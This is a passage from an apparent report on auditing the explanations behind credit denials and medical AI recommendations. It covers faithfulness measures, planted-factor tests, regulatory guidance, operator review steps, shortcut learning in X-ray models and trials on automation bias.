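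In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, so an audit of its decisions would have found no racial bias. However, the average difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups grew through almost all the layers before nearly vanishing in the last.

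The researchers then amplified this difference and added it to the model's middle layers while it processed 32 approved applications with White names. At the highest strength, 40 times the original difference, almost all the approvals became denials. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, though they were also smaller to begin with. Applying the difference in the opposite direction to denied applications with Black names changed far fewer decisions. In a second model, Qwen2.5, decisions on applications with Black names were easier to flip, and in a third, Llama 3.1, the method did not reliably flip decisions.

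These results show that a model with equal approval rates can still hold information about race. The reversals happened only when the researchers pushed the model artificially, so they don't show that race influenced any ordinary decision. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders, tools that split the model's internal numbers into features people can name, and found no feature for race. Internal evidence can therefore give a reviewer a reason to test a model more thoroughly, but so far it can't provide the reasons for one applicant's refusal. Gathering it also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

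### Using a stated rationale responsibly

A language model might read the notes of the man with a cough and suggest pneumonia, citing a fever, a raised white cell count and a shadow on the lung. The hospital should first check each claim against his record. This check catches invented findings and results taken from another patient's chart. It wouldn't have caught the problem in the janitor's case, because the figures there were correct.

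The next step is to change the inputs and run the model several times on each version, because the output can vary. If changing the white cell count to normal makes no difference, the other two findings may have been enough, so the hospital should also remove the findings in pairs and then all together. If the model still suggests pneumonia without any of the three, those findings don't explain its answer. The hospital should also change details that the rationale leaves out, such as the patient's sex or the style of the notes.

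Tests on one file can miss small effects. If the effect were 6 percentage points, a lender comparing 50 pairs of applications would expect only about three more changes in one direction than in the other, which chance could easily produce. The lender would need hundreds of pairs or more to detect the effect reliably, and it should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

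A lender shouldn't copy a language model's untested rationale into a denial letter, because it may not give the actual reasons. It is safer to let a conventional scoring model make the decision, compute the key factors from that model, and use the language model only to put them into words. The wording still needs checking. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that language models copied at least 90% of input values correctly on every dataset but made more mistakes about the factors' direction and order. One model, on its worst dataset, got 81% of the directions and 72% of the ranks right. Some models described favorable factors as risks, which in a denial letter would mean listing an applicant's strength as a reason for refusing her. The lender can compare every sentence with the computed numbers before sending the letter, which it can't do when a language model explains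 its own answer.

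## Testing the explanations and reviewing decisions for compliance

Unlike a refused applicant, a reviewer can run the model again on the applicant's file and compare the result with the denial letter. This check is more useful if the reviewer did not build the model. O'Shaughnessy draws on work by Metcalf and colleagues, who argue that accountability requires someone to supply information about a system, a forum to judge it, and consequences. When developers are the only people using an explanation tool, they do all of this themselves.

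### Reconstructing a decision

The reviewer starts with one refusal, such as that of the woman who scored 596, and tries to reproduce both the score and the reasons. This takes several records:

| Record | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version in use that day | The bank may have retrained the model since |
| Inputs as the model received them | Her credit file has probably changed |
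| Cutoff, gray band and automatic refusal rules | They turn the score into a decision |
| Explanation method, grouping of inputs and reference profile | Each can change the list of reasons |
| The letter as sent | Staff may have edited the computed reasons |
| Any human override, with the notes behind it | The reasons may have to come from the underwriter |

Section 1002.12 of Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, the information it used to evaluate her and its notice to her for 25 months after telling her the decision. The section doesn't specifically mention model versions or reference profiles, so a lender might keep all the required records and still be unable to reproduce the reasons in the notice.

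Running the right model on the right inputs should give exactly 596. Suppose the reviewer uses the woman's current credit file by mistake, and she has paid down her cards since the refusal. Her score is now 610. Card balances drop from second place on her list to third, because they lower her score by 8 points instead of 22, while her time in job still lowers it by 9. This would make the bank's letter look wrong even though it was right. If the score doesn't match even with the original inputs, one of the records must be wrong, and the reviewer has to find out which before checking the reasons. Some methods estimate Shapley values from random samples, so the bank should also store the random seed, the number that lets the software repeat the same draws.

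If an underwriter refused someone who had passed the cutoff, the reviewer should check the denial letter against the underwriter's notes instead of the model. If underwriters approved 30 people below the cutoff, with scores between 590 and 619, the reviewer should also ask what those files contained that the file of an applicant denied below the cutoff didn't.

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three federal agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology from banks that buy their models, but still consider it important to validate vendor products. In practice, the bank needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep old versions of the model and run them on request.

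### Replacing the listed factors, or keeping only those

Once the reviewer can reproduce a letter, they can test how faithful it is. Two common measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues take both from 2020 work by DeYoung and colleagues, who deleted words from text. For a loan, the reviewer instead replaces factors with the reference profile's values.

Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the reviewer replaces the listed factors. A large fall suggests that the refusal depended on them. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when the reviewer keeps the listed factors and replaces all the others. A lower sufficiency score is better, because it means that the listed factors nearly produce the output by themselves.

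comprehensiveness = f(applicant) − f(applicant with the listed factors replaced)

sufficiency = f(applicant) − f(applicant with all other factors replaced)

The man with high utilization (U), a delinquency (D) and a short credit history (H) had log-odds of default 2.7 above the reference profile's, and the lender refuses anyone more than 1.0 above it. A denial letter limited to two reasons could list U and D, U and H, or D and H.

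| Factors listed | Output after replacing them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U and D | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| U and H | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| D and H | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

U and D score higher on comprehensiveness, while U and H score higher on sufficiency. The rankings differ because the model adds an extra 0.8 when high utilization and a short history occur together. In the comprehensiveness test, replacing U removes that 0.8 whether the letter lists H or D with it, leaving only the unlisted factor's own effect, which is 0.3 for H and 0.6 for D. In the sufficiency test, the 0.8 remains only when the two factors kept are U and H.

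The two scores would still differ under more careful measurement, because each is already exact. Shanklin and colleagues express eight published measures in a common form and attribute such conflicts to the ambiguity of a bare list of factors as a claim about the model. The measures differ in which altered files they use, which change in output they count in the explanation's favor, and how they combine the results.

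Shanklin and colleagues choose a measure by considering what the explanation is supposed to explain, which rules govern it and what purpose it serves. They don't apply this approach to the choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a denial letter, but it favors comprehensiveness. A letter is supposed to help the applicant correct errors and improve his position, so it matters whether the refusal would go away if the listed problems did. The ban on omitting a principal reason also favors comprehensiveness, because if a letter leaves out a factor with a large effect of its own, the output stays high after the reviewer replaces the listed factors. Sufficiency tests whether the listed factors would have led to a refusal by themselves. If they wouldn't have, the reviewer should find out what else contributed.

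The reviewer can also compare both altered outputs with the cutoff. Replacing any of the three pairs would get the man approved. Keeping only U and D, or only U and H, would still get him refused, so a letter listing either pair passes. Keeping only D and H gives an output of 0.9, which would get him approved, so a letter listing that pair fails. Listing all three factors would give perfect scores on both measures, 2.7 and 0. The conflict exists only because the letter has room for two reasons, a limit that Regulation B does not set.

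A third kind of measure checks whether the numbers behind the list predict the model's behavior. His Shapley values are 1.4 for U, 0.6 for D and 0.7 for H, which suggests that replacing U alone would lower the output by 1.4, but the output falls by 1.8. Of the six ways to replace one or two factors, four give a result 0.4 away from the prediction. In an additive model every prediction would be exact, so a reviewer who finds errors like these can conclude that the model has joint effects and that the letter may have split one between factors.

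Lenders should avoid testing a method with a score that the method already maximizes. Shanklin and colleagues show that picking the factors with the largest Shapley values is equivalent to maximizing a particular faithfulness score. The score measures whether the output falls further when the replaced group includes more of the listed factors. For this man, the correlation is 0.72 for U and H, 0.62 for U and D, and −0.05 for D and H. If a lender chose reasons by Shapley value and then used this score to compare them with other lists of the same length, the lender's list would always score highest.

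### Planting a factor and scrambling the model

These measures test one letter at a time. A bank also needs to know whether its explanation software would reveal a factor that nobody expected. It can test this by adding an unexpected factor to a copy of the model, so that the copy adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every applicant whose application number ends in 7. It then runs the altered copy through the same software that produces its letters.

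For applicants whose application number ends in 7, that number should contribute exactly 1.5, provided that the reference profile's number ends in another digit. For everyone else it should contribute nothing. The bank should check the finished letters as well as the calculated contributions. If the software has no phrase for application numbers, it may skip that factor without warning and list the next one, which would be a serious fault even though the calculation was correct.

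The bank can make the test harder by planting factors that attribution methods handle badly. If the penalty applies only to applicants who also have high utilization, baseline Shapley assigns the application number an influence of 0.75 instead of 1.5, which may be too little for it to be listed. The bank can also add a second input that is always identical to the last digit, to check whether the software assigns influence to an input the model never uses.

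Developers can also plant a factor in the training data, for example by editing past records so that people with a 7 default more often. The result is harder to interpret because the model may not learn the pattern, in which case a list that omits it would be correct. But this may be the only practical method for software that reads X-rays. A developer could add a small letter P to the corner of the training images that show pneumonia, train the model, and then add the letter to healthy X-rays. If the model's estimates of pneumonia rise, it has learned to use the letter, and a faithful heat map should highlight it.

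In a scrambled-model test, the developer destroys what the model has learned and checks whether the explanations change. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where they replaced a trained network's internal weights with random ones. Some methods produced much the same map before and after, so their maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

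A lender can do something similar by shuffling the records of who repaid and who defaulted, then training a new model on them. Suppose it recomputes the leading reason for 400 refused applicants, and 310 get the same reason as before. With ten factors, chance would produce roughly 40 matches. Baseline Shapley runs the model to calculate its results, so the cause of the extra matches is more likely to be elsewhere in the lender's system. The software may still be connected to the old model, or it may rank its phrases in a fixed order.

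A method can pass this test and still describe the model badly. For example, the plain gradient changes when the model changes, but it can miss the factor that accounts for most of an applicant's gap.

Reviewers can test factors by removing them from the data and training a new model. This avoids the unrealistic files that replacing factors one at a time can create. But the result isn't direct evidence about the model that refused the applicant, because it describes the new model, which may have learned to get the same information from a correlated input.

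### An evaluation of commercial tools

FinRegLab, with two Stanford professors, ran the main study described here that tests explanation software for lenders. It published a first version in April 2022 and an expanded one in July 2023. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested products from seven companies, including Zest AI and H2O.ai, as well as open-source software.

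The team built a range of underwriting models for the study and applied the tools to them. According to FinRegLab, one check was whether different tools produced consistent results for the same question about the same model. The 2023 version added an evaluation of how well the tools help banks manage model risk.

FinRegLab concluded that "some explainability tools" can provide important information about how machine-learning models operate. This doesn't cover every tool, so a product's inclusion in the study isn't evidence to a buyer that it works. Consistency between tools is weaker evidence than faithfulness, since two tools can share the same flaw. But if tools give different results for the same question, at least one is wrong or is measuring something slightly different.

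The study is more than three years old, and the companies may have changed their products since. Sudjianto and Burakov's 2026 simulations tested a method and its reference profiles, not the software that lenders buy. A lender should therefore run the planted-factor and scrambled-model tests on its own system, including the part that turns factors into sentences.

### Checking a year of letters

A bank that refused loans to 20,000 people last year can't examine every denial letter by hand. Suppose its compliance officer picks 1,000 letters at random, recomputes the reasons and finds errors in 20. That suggests about 400 of the year's letters have errors, with a likely range of about 250 to 610. If she found no errors in the sample, there could still be as many as about 60 letters with errors in the full year.

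The reviewer has to decide what counts as an error before she looks at any letters. A letter is clearly wrong if it lists a factor that helped the applicant or played no part in the score. It is also wrong if it leaves out a factor that mattered more than those it lists. Listing two reasons in the wrong order isn't an error under Regulation B, which doesn't require lenders to rank them, but it would be an error in the separate list of key factors that accompanies a credit score.

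A random sample can miss rare problems. If 1% of the refusals came from underwriters overriding the model, the 1,000 letters would include only about ten of them. The officer should sample overrides separately, along with letters that contain unusual reasons or wording that staff typed themselves.

If the bank can recompute reasons automatically, it can also compare all 20,000 letters with the results and manually review any mismatches. It still needs the manual sample, because the automatic comparison would use the same reference profile and phrases as the original letters and would repeat any error in either.

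She should also track how often each reason appears. Suppose "time in current job" is the leading reason for 12% of 500 refusals in March and 31% of 500 in April. That is far too large a change to be chance, but it could have several causes:

- More people who recently changed jobs applied in April.
- The bank retrained its model or updated its reference profile.
- The company that supplies employment data began sending zeros for missing values.

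To narrow down the possible causes, the officer runs April's applications through March's model, reference profile and letter software. If the share drops back to about 12%, the bank's changes caused the rise. If it stays near 31%, she should check the inputs. An unusual number of applicants with exactly zero months in their jobs would suggest a broken data feed. In that case, the letters would describe the model accurately, but the bank would have denied people loans because of false information.

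Monitoring a model's accuracy may not reveal such a shift, because when two inputs are correlated, retraining can change the leading reason and leave the predictions almost the same. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance describes monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. A bank that sends denial letters needs to monitor the reasons in them separately.

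### Comparing groups and looking for proxies

Lenders send denial letters only to the applicants they refuse, so the letters don't show how many others were approved. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 200 | 400 |
| Leading reason: missed payments | 100 (50% of refusals) | 200 (50%) |
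| Leading reason: card balances | 60 (30%) | 120 (30%) |
| Leading reason: time in job | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) |

The lender approves 80% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B, so it refuses people in group B twice as often. Each reason accounts for the same share of refusals in both groups, so a reviewer who reads only the letters would see no difference. To notice the gap, the reviewer needs statistics on outcomes, starting with the approval rates.

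The reasons become useful once the reviewer knows about the gap. Here the gap is spread proportionally across all three factors. If all 200 extra refusals in group B had the same leading reason, the reviewer would know which factor to investigate. Such a pattern is easier to see if the reviewer divides the number of times each reason appears by the number of applicants instead of the number of refusals.

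A gap in approval rates doesn't show whether the lender's score is accurate for both groups, but the reviewer can test this by comparing repayment among approved borrowers with the same score. If those in group B repay more often than those in group A, the score is probably too harsh on group B. The comparison leaves out refused applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. US lenders generally can't ask car-loan applicants about their race, so reviewers often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error to all these figures.

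A Massachusetts case involved a factor that may have worked as a proxy. Earnest Operations, a student loan company, used the Cohort Default Rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. All applicants from the same college get the same value, however well they have managed their own money. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company failed to reduce the risk that its models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that the alleged harm fell disproportionately on Black and Hispanic applicants.

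A faithful letter could have listed such a variable as "college attended". That would have alerted a reviewer to an unusual factor, but the reviewer would have needed data on many applicants to show that it affected racial groups differently. And if the variable often ranked fifth, most letters wouldn't have mentioned it.

To judge a suspected proxy, the reviewer can retrain the model without it and compare the results. Suppose the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter falls from 0.790 to 0.788, while the gap in approval rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. The variable added very little accuracy but accounted for a substantial part of the gap, so the lender would struggle to justify using it. If the gap hardly changes, the model may be getting the same information from other inputs, and the reviewer should try removing those inputs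 along with the variable.

Software can automate this search by training many models and looking for one that predicts about as well but has smaller gaps. A short paper from the FinRegLab study, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that tools of this kind improved fairness measures. A reviewer still has to decide which measure matters and how much accuracy the lender should give up for it.

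Unequal outcomes alone no longer breach Regulation B, but they may breach state law. They can also help a reviewer find a proxy that someone chose in order to discriminate.

### What bank examiners look at

The current federal guidance on models gives bank examiners no detailed procedure for testing the reasons for loan denials. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued that guidance on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 document that O'Shaughnessy discussed, but it kept the principle of effective challenge by independent experts.

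The Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound, but they don't discuss denial letters. They define model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences, so an inaccurate letter seems to matter mainly because it might cost the bank money.

The guidance is mostly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes a letter's wording. It also excludes simple rule-based processes, so it might not cover a rule that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, even though comment 8 to Regulation B specifically covers the resulting letters.

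The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which accompanied the new guidance, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI.

State regulators have gone further on AI, and they also supervise many lenders that aren't banks. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework for their examiners, which National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* describes. It has four main parts:

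- A core guide contains opening questions, a list of documents to request, and procedures on governance, AI inventories and generative AI.
- A work program gives examiners more detail on how to apply the guide.
- Supplements for nonbanks cover outside vendors, model risk and consumer protection.
- An optional worksheet helps examiners sort uses of AI by risk.

The framework adds no new legal duties, and each state decides how much of it to use. An examiner who follows it will probably begin by asking where a lender uses AI, who is responsible and which vendors are involved. Those questions don't test whether an individual denial letter is accurate. But a lender that can't identify which model version it used to deny an application would have trouble answering them and reconstructing the decision.

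Alabama's banking department told its banks on 4 November that it would include the framework in examinations from 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that Connecticut also plans to review AI systems and their governance. Michigan's regulator expects lenders to have a written AI program and to make decisions that "are not inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". The ban on inaccurate decisions comes closest to requiring the tests described here, though the letter explaining an accurate decision can still be wrong.

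### Penalties for inaccurate reasons

Regulators have used existing law to act against inaccurate letters, without special rules for AI. On 8 November 2023, the CFPB entered into a consent order with a major bank. The agency alleged, among other things, that the bank had not accurately and adequately told applicants the specific reasons for adverse action, according to Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023), a blog post by a company that sells compliance software.

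The Earnest settlement, announced on 10 July 2025, is more directly about algorithms, and the company agreed to pay $2.5 million. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in the settlement document that Earnest's notices were inaccurate and not specific enough, in violation of ECOA and Regulation B. It also alleged that Earnest had failed to guard against unequal outcomes in its algorithms and staff decisions. The office brought all these allegations under the state's consumer protection law, so the federal change on disparate impact doesn't automatically rule out similar cases in Massachusetts.

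The $2.5 million settlement isn't a court ruling and covered several allegations, so it doesn't show what inaccurate letters alone would cost a lender. National Law Review reports that regulators criticized the oversight of the models and of the process for overriding them, as well as the lack of testing for discriminatory effects. A review that only sampled letters would have covered only some of these problems.

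Earnest also had what the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office called a "Knockout Rule", which automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The company gave up both the rule and the Cohort Default Rate variable, and agreed to new governance measures. Letters about automatic refusals are among the easiest for a reviewer to check, because comment 8 requires each one to name the fact that triggered the refusal. The number of letters that give that fact as the reason should match the number of people the rule turned away.

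## Checking a single recommendation

An underwriter or clinician usually has one recommendation, a short list of factors and no tools for testing the model. But she has the file and often access to the applicant or patient, so she can check things that a reviewer months later can't.

### Five steps for the operator

1. Form a view before looking at the recommendation, where time allows, and write it down in a few words.
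2. Check that each listed factor is true in the file, including whose record it comes from and its date.
3. Ask whether the factor bears on the question.
4. Look for important facts that the list omits.
5. Follow the recommendation, override it or escalate the case, and record the reason.

The first step gives her something to compare the recommendation with. Once she has read "probable pneumonia", she can't find out what she would have thought without it. The second step requires no knowledge of the model, so she has little reason to skip it. The fourth is the hardest, because nothing on the screen prompts her to do it. Comparing the first note with the list helps, because it shows which facts the list leaves out.

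In the last step, if an input is wrong, she corrects it and has the system score the case again. She overrides the system when the inputs are right but she knows something the model doesn't take into account. A reviewer can't check her reasoning from a record that reads only "reviewed and agreed". If an applicant has a legal right to human review, the second person can follow the same steps, preferably forming a view before seeing the first person's notes.

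### A loan file with two errors

Before looking at the score for the $12,000 car loan, the underwriter reads the application and writes "two jobs, some card debt, probably approve". The system gives the application a score of 596 and recommends refusal. It lists missed payments (40 points lost), card balances (22) and time in current job (9).

She checks the missed payments first. The credit report shows two, and one is on a store card that belongs to a stranger with the same name, registered at an address where the applicant has never lived. Removing that missed payment restores 15 of the 40 points and brings the score to 611, still short of 620. The card balances match the applicant's statements. The applicant has been in her job for seven months, as recorded, although she did the same work for another employer for six years.

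The underwriter has found one error using the list, but if she stopped here, she would refuse the loan believing that she had checked everything. The bank's software also got the applicant's income wrong because it read only one of two payslips. The resulting figure happened to equal the reference borrower's income, so income did not appear on the list. The underwriter finds this mistake only because her own note mentions two jobs. Counting the second payslip adds 12 points, and the applicant passes with 623.

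The model itself approves the corrected file, so the underwriter hasn't overridden anything. She records both corrections and tells the compliance officer that the software may be skipping second payslips, since other applicants may have lost points the same way. Approving the loan at 611 because of the six years of similar work would have been an override, and the reviewer would have needed to know her reason.

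### A patient with two errors

The clinician examines the man with a cough and writes "chest infection? Left calf swollen, long flight two days ago". The software then displays "probable pneumonia", based on the shadow in his lung, his fever and his raised white cell count.

A nurse took the temperature twenty minutes ago. The white cell count comes from a blood test five weeks ago, when the patient had an infected tooth, and today's sample is still in the laboratory. If the list hadn't included the count, the clinician would have had no particular reason to look up its date. Without the count, the case for pneumonia is weaker, though the fever and the shadow still support it.

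The swollen calf is a bigger problem, because a blood clot that travels from the leg to the lung can also cause a cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray. The software doesn't use examination findings or travel history, so it could not have listed the swelling as a factor. The three factors it did list might accurately explain its output and still point her toward the wrong disease. She orders a scan that can show a clot, asks a senior colleague whether to start treatment before the result, and records her reasons.

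A screen showing every input would have helped the underwriter find the missing payslip, but it wouldn't have helped the clinician, because the fact she needed was never an input.

### The asthma rule

A factor can match the person's file and accurately reflect what the model used, but still mislead. The best-known example is a pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* how researchers found the pattern and what they did about it.

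In the mid-1990s, a US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression. Researchers noticed that the data linked asthma to a lower risk of death because a less accurate system produced rules they could read. The link reflected the extra care that asthmatic patients had received, usually in intensive care.

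The researchers knew several ways to remove this pattern from the neural network, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could see and change the asthma term.

The third step of the procedure addresses this kind of fault. The model had learned which patients died given the care they received, but the hospital wanted to know which patients would be in danger without that care. Asthma lowers the risk when patients receive that care but raises it when they don't.

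In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model, with a few interactions between pairs of inputs, on data from the same project covering 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model again treated asthma as lowering risk. It did the same with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert could delete any of these terms or redraw its curve without retraining the rest of the model. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the complex ones the researchers compared it with, scoring 0.857 on the same ranking measure against 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

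The researchers found these faults by looking at the whole model, and a list of factors for one patient might not have shown them. If the software lists only what raised a patient's risk, asthma never appears, because the model treats it as lowering risk, and the clinician sees only a reassuringly low estimate. A recommendation to send someone home therefore needs a list of what lowered the estimate. That list helps only if the clinician finds the faulty entry strange. Most doctors would question an entry saying that asthma lowers risk, but they might not question one saying that a history of chest pain does.

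Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with nearly 4,000 inputs, and for one patient the six largest factors were all drugs. Several were for cancer or for nausea from chemotherapy, which suggested aggressive treatment of a cancer that wasn't responding well. The model had learned only an association between the drugs and readmission, so the reader had to supply that medical explanation. A doctor could learn a lot from the list, but would be wrong to conclude that stopping the drugs would keep the patient out of hospital.

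### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

Checking a recommendation sometimes requires knowledge that no clinician could reasonably have. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on images from both sources and from Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Sorting the images by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the ranking measure.

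A model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. To test whether it had used the difference between the hospitals, the researchers built training sets with the same total number of pneumonia cases but varied how many came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | Score on the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
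|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the National Institutes of Health | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals in the training data had equal rates of the disease, recognizing the hospital didn't help the model, and it did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates were very unequal, the model looked much better at those hospitals but did much worse elsewhere. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

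The researchers trained a separate network to recognize the hospital, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from those two hospitals. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Because these heat maps came from the hospital network and not the pneumonia model, they show that the token reveals the hospital, but not that any particular pneumonia estimate depended on it.

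A clinician who saw a pneumonia heat map with a bright corner would recognize the shortcut only if she knew that the tokens differ between hospitals and that the hospitals in the training data had very different pneumonia rates. A model can also identify the hospital without the token. On average, about 73% of the regions in an image were each enough to identify the National Institutes of Health with at least 95% certainty, so a model could use the hospital without any suspicious spot appearing on the map. Zech and colleagues themselves noticed only on manual review that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its images with inverted colors and a text label for portable scanners.

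The score of 0.815 in Indiana would have been a much better warning than any heat map. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that COVID-19 models also lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. An operator can't run this kind of test on a single patient, but she can ask whether anyone has run it on patients from her own hospital.

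### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps along with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

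Without the model, they made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased model by 2.3 points, but this could easily be chance because the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial leaves open whether heat maps help against errors, but clinicians who saw them still lost about nine points. This is a problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a suggestion.

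One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. To catch the bias, a clinician had to notice that the colored area showed thin bone, connect thin bone with age, and suspect that the model was using age instead of signs of disease. A written factor, "age 80 or over", would have made most of that work unnecessary. The trial tested only heat maps, so it is weaker evidence against lists of named factors.

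*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also overstates the result. It cites the 9.1-point loss among evidence that transparency can be counterproductive, but doesn't mention that clinicians lost 11.3 points when they had no explanation. On the trial's averages, heat maps were slightly better than no explanation with both the standard and the biased model. Without explanations, the gains and losses for a clinician who uses both models cancel out when about 20% of cases come from the biased one. With heat maps, that figure is about 33%. The intervals are too wide to take either number literally, but a hospital could have a reason to show explanations even if they don't help staff spot errors.

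### Other trials and meta-analyses

More recent studies mostly report small gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on patients with and without melanoma) of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

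In an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review that describes the experiment, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

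*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles in a range of fields. People given AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no support, but only a little better than people given the predictions alone, a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains from explanations, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or similar examples) made no significant difference.

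A gain in average accuracy doesn't show that people catch the AI's errors, and some trials can't measure whether they do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow the advice more often would have improved their results.

An explanation's effect also depends on the reader's expertise. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The study's lead author says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), the explanations, some of them written by language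 models, increased automation bias among the lay participants, while experienced physicians were less swayed by wrong advice.

None of the individual trials described here involved loan officers, so their results may not carry over to lending. An underwriter can look up most of the listed factors in a document, which should make errors easier to catch than on an X-ray. But she never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid, so she gets little chance to learn from wrong refusals.

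### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias affects people even when the software gives no reasons. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. The drop was smaller but still large among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

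Forming a view first doesn't fully prevent this either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, reports that wrong AI advice led people to abandon a correct assessment at a rate of 7%. A larger trial on lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), had similar results. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and pathologists did worse because they adopted its error in 12. That is 0.2% of all readings but, assuming all 12 were among the 120, 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The first figure is low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong, so a hospital that reports only that figure leaves out how often pathologists adopt the errors that do occur.

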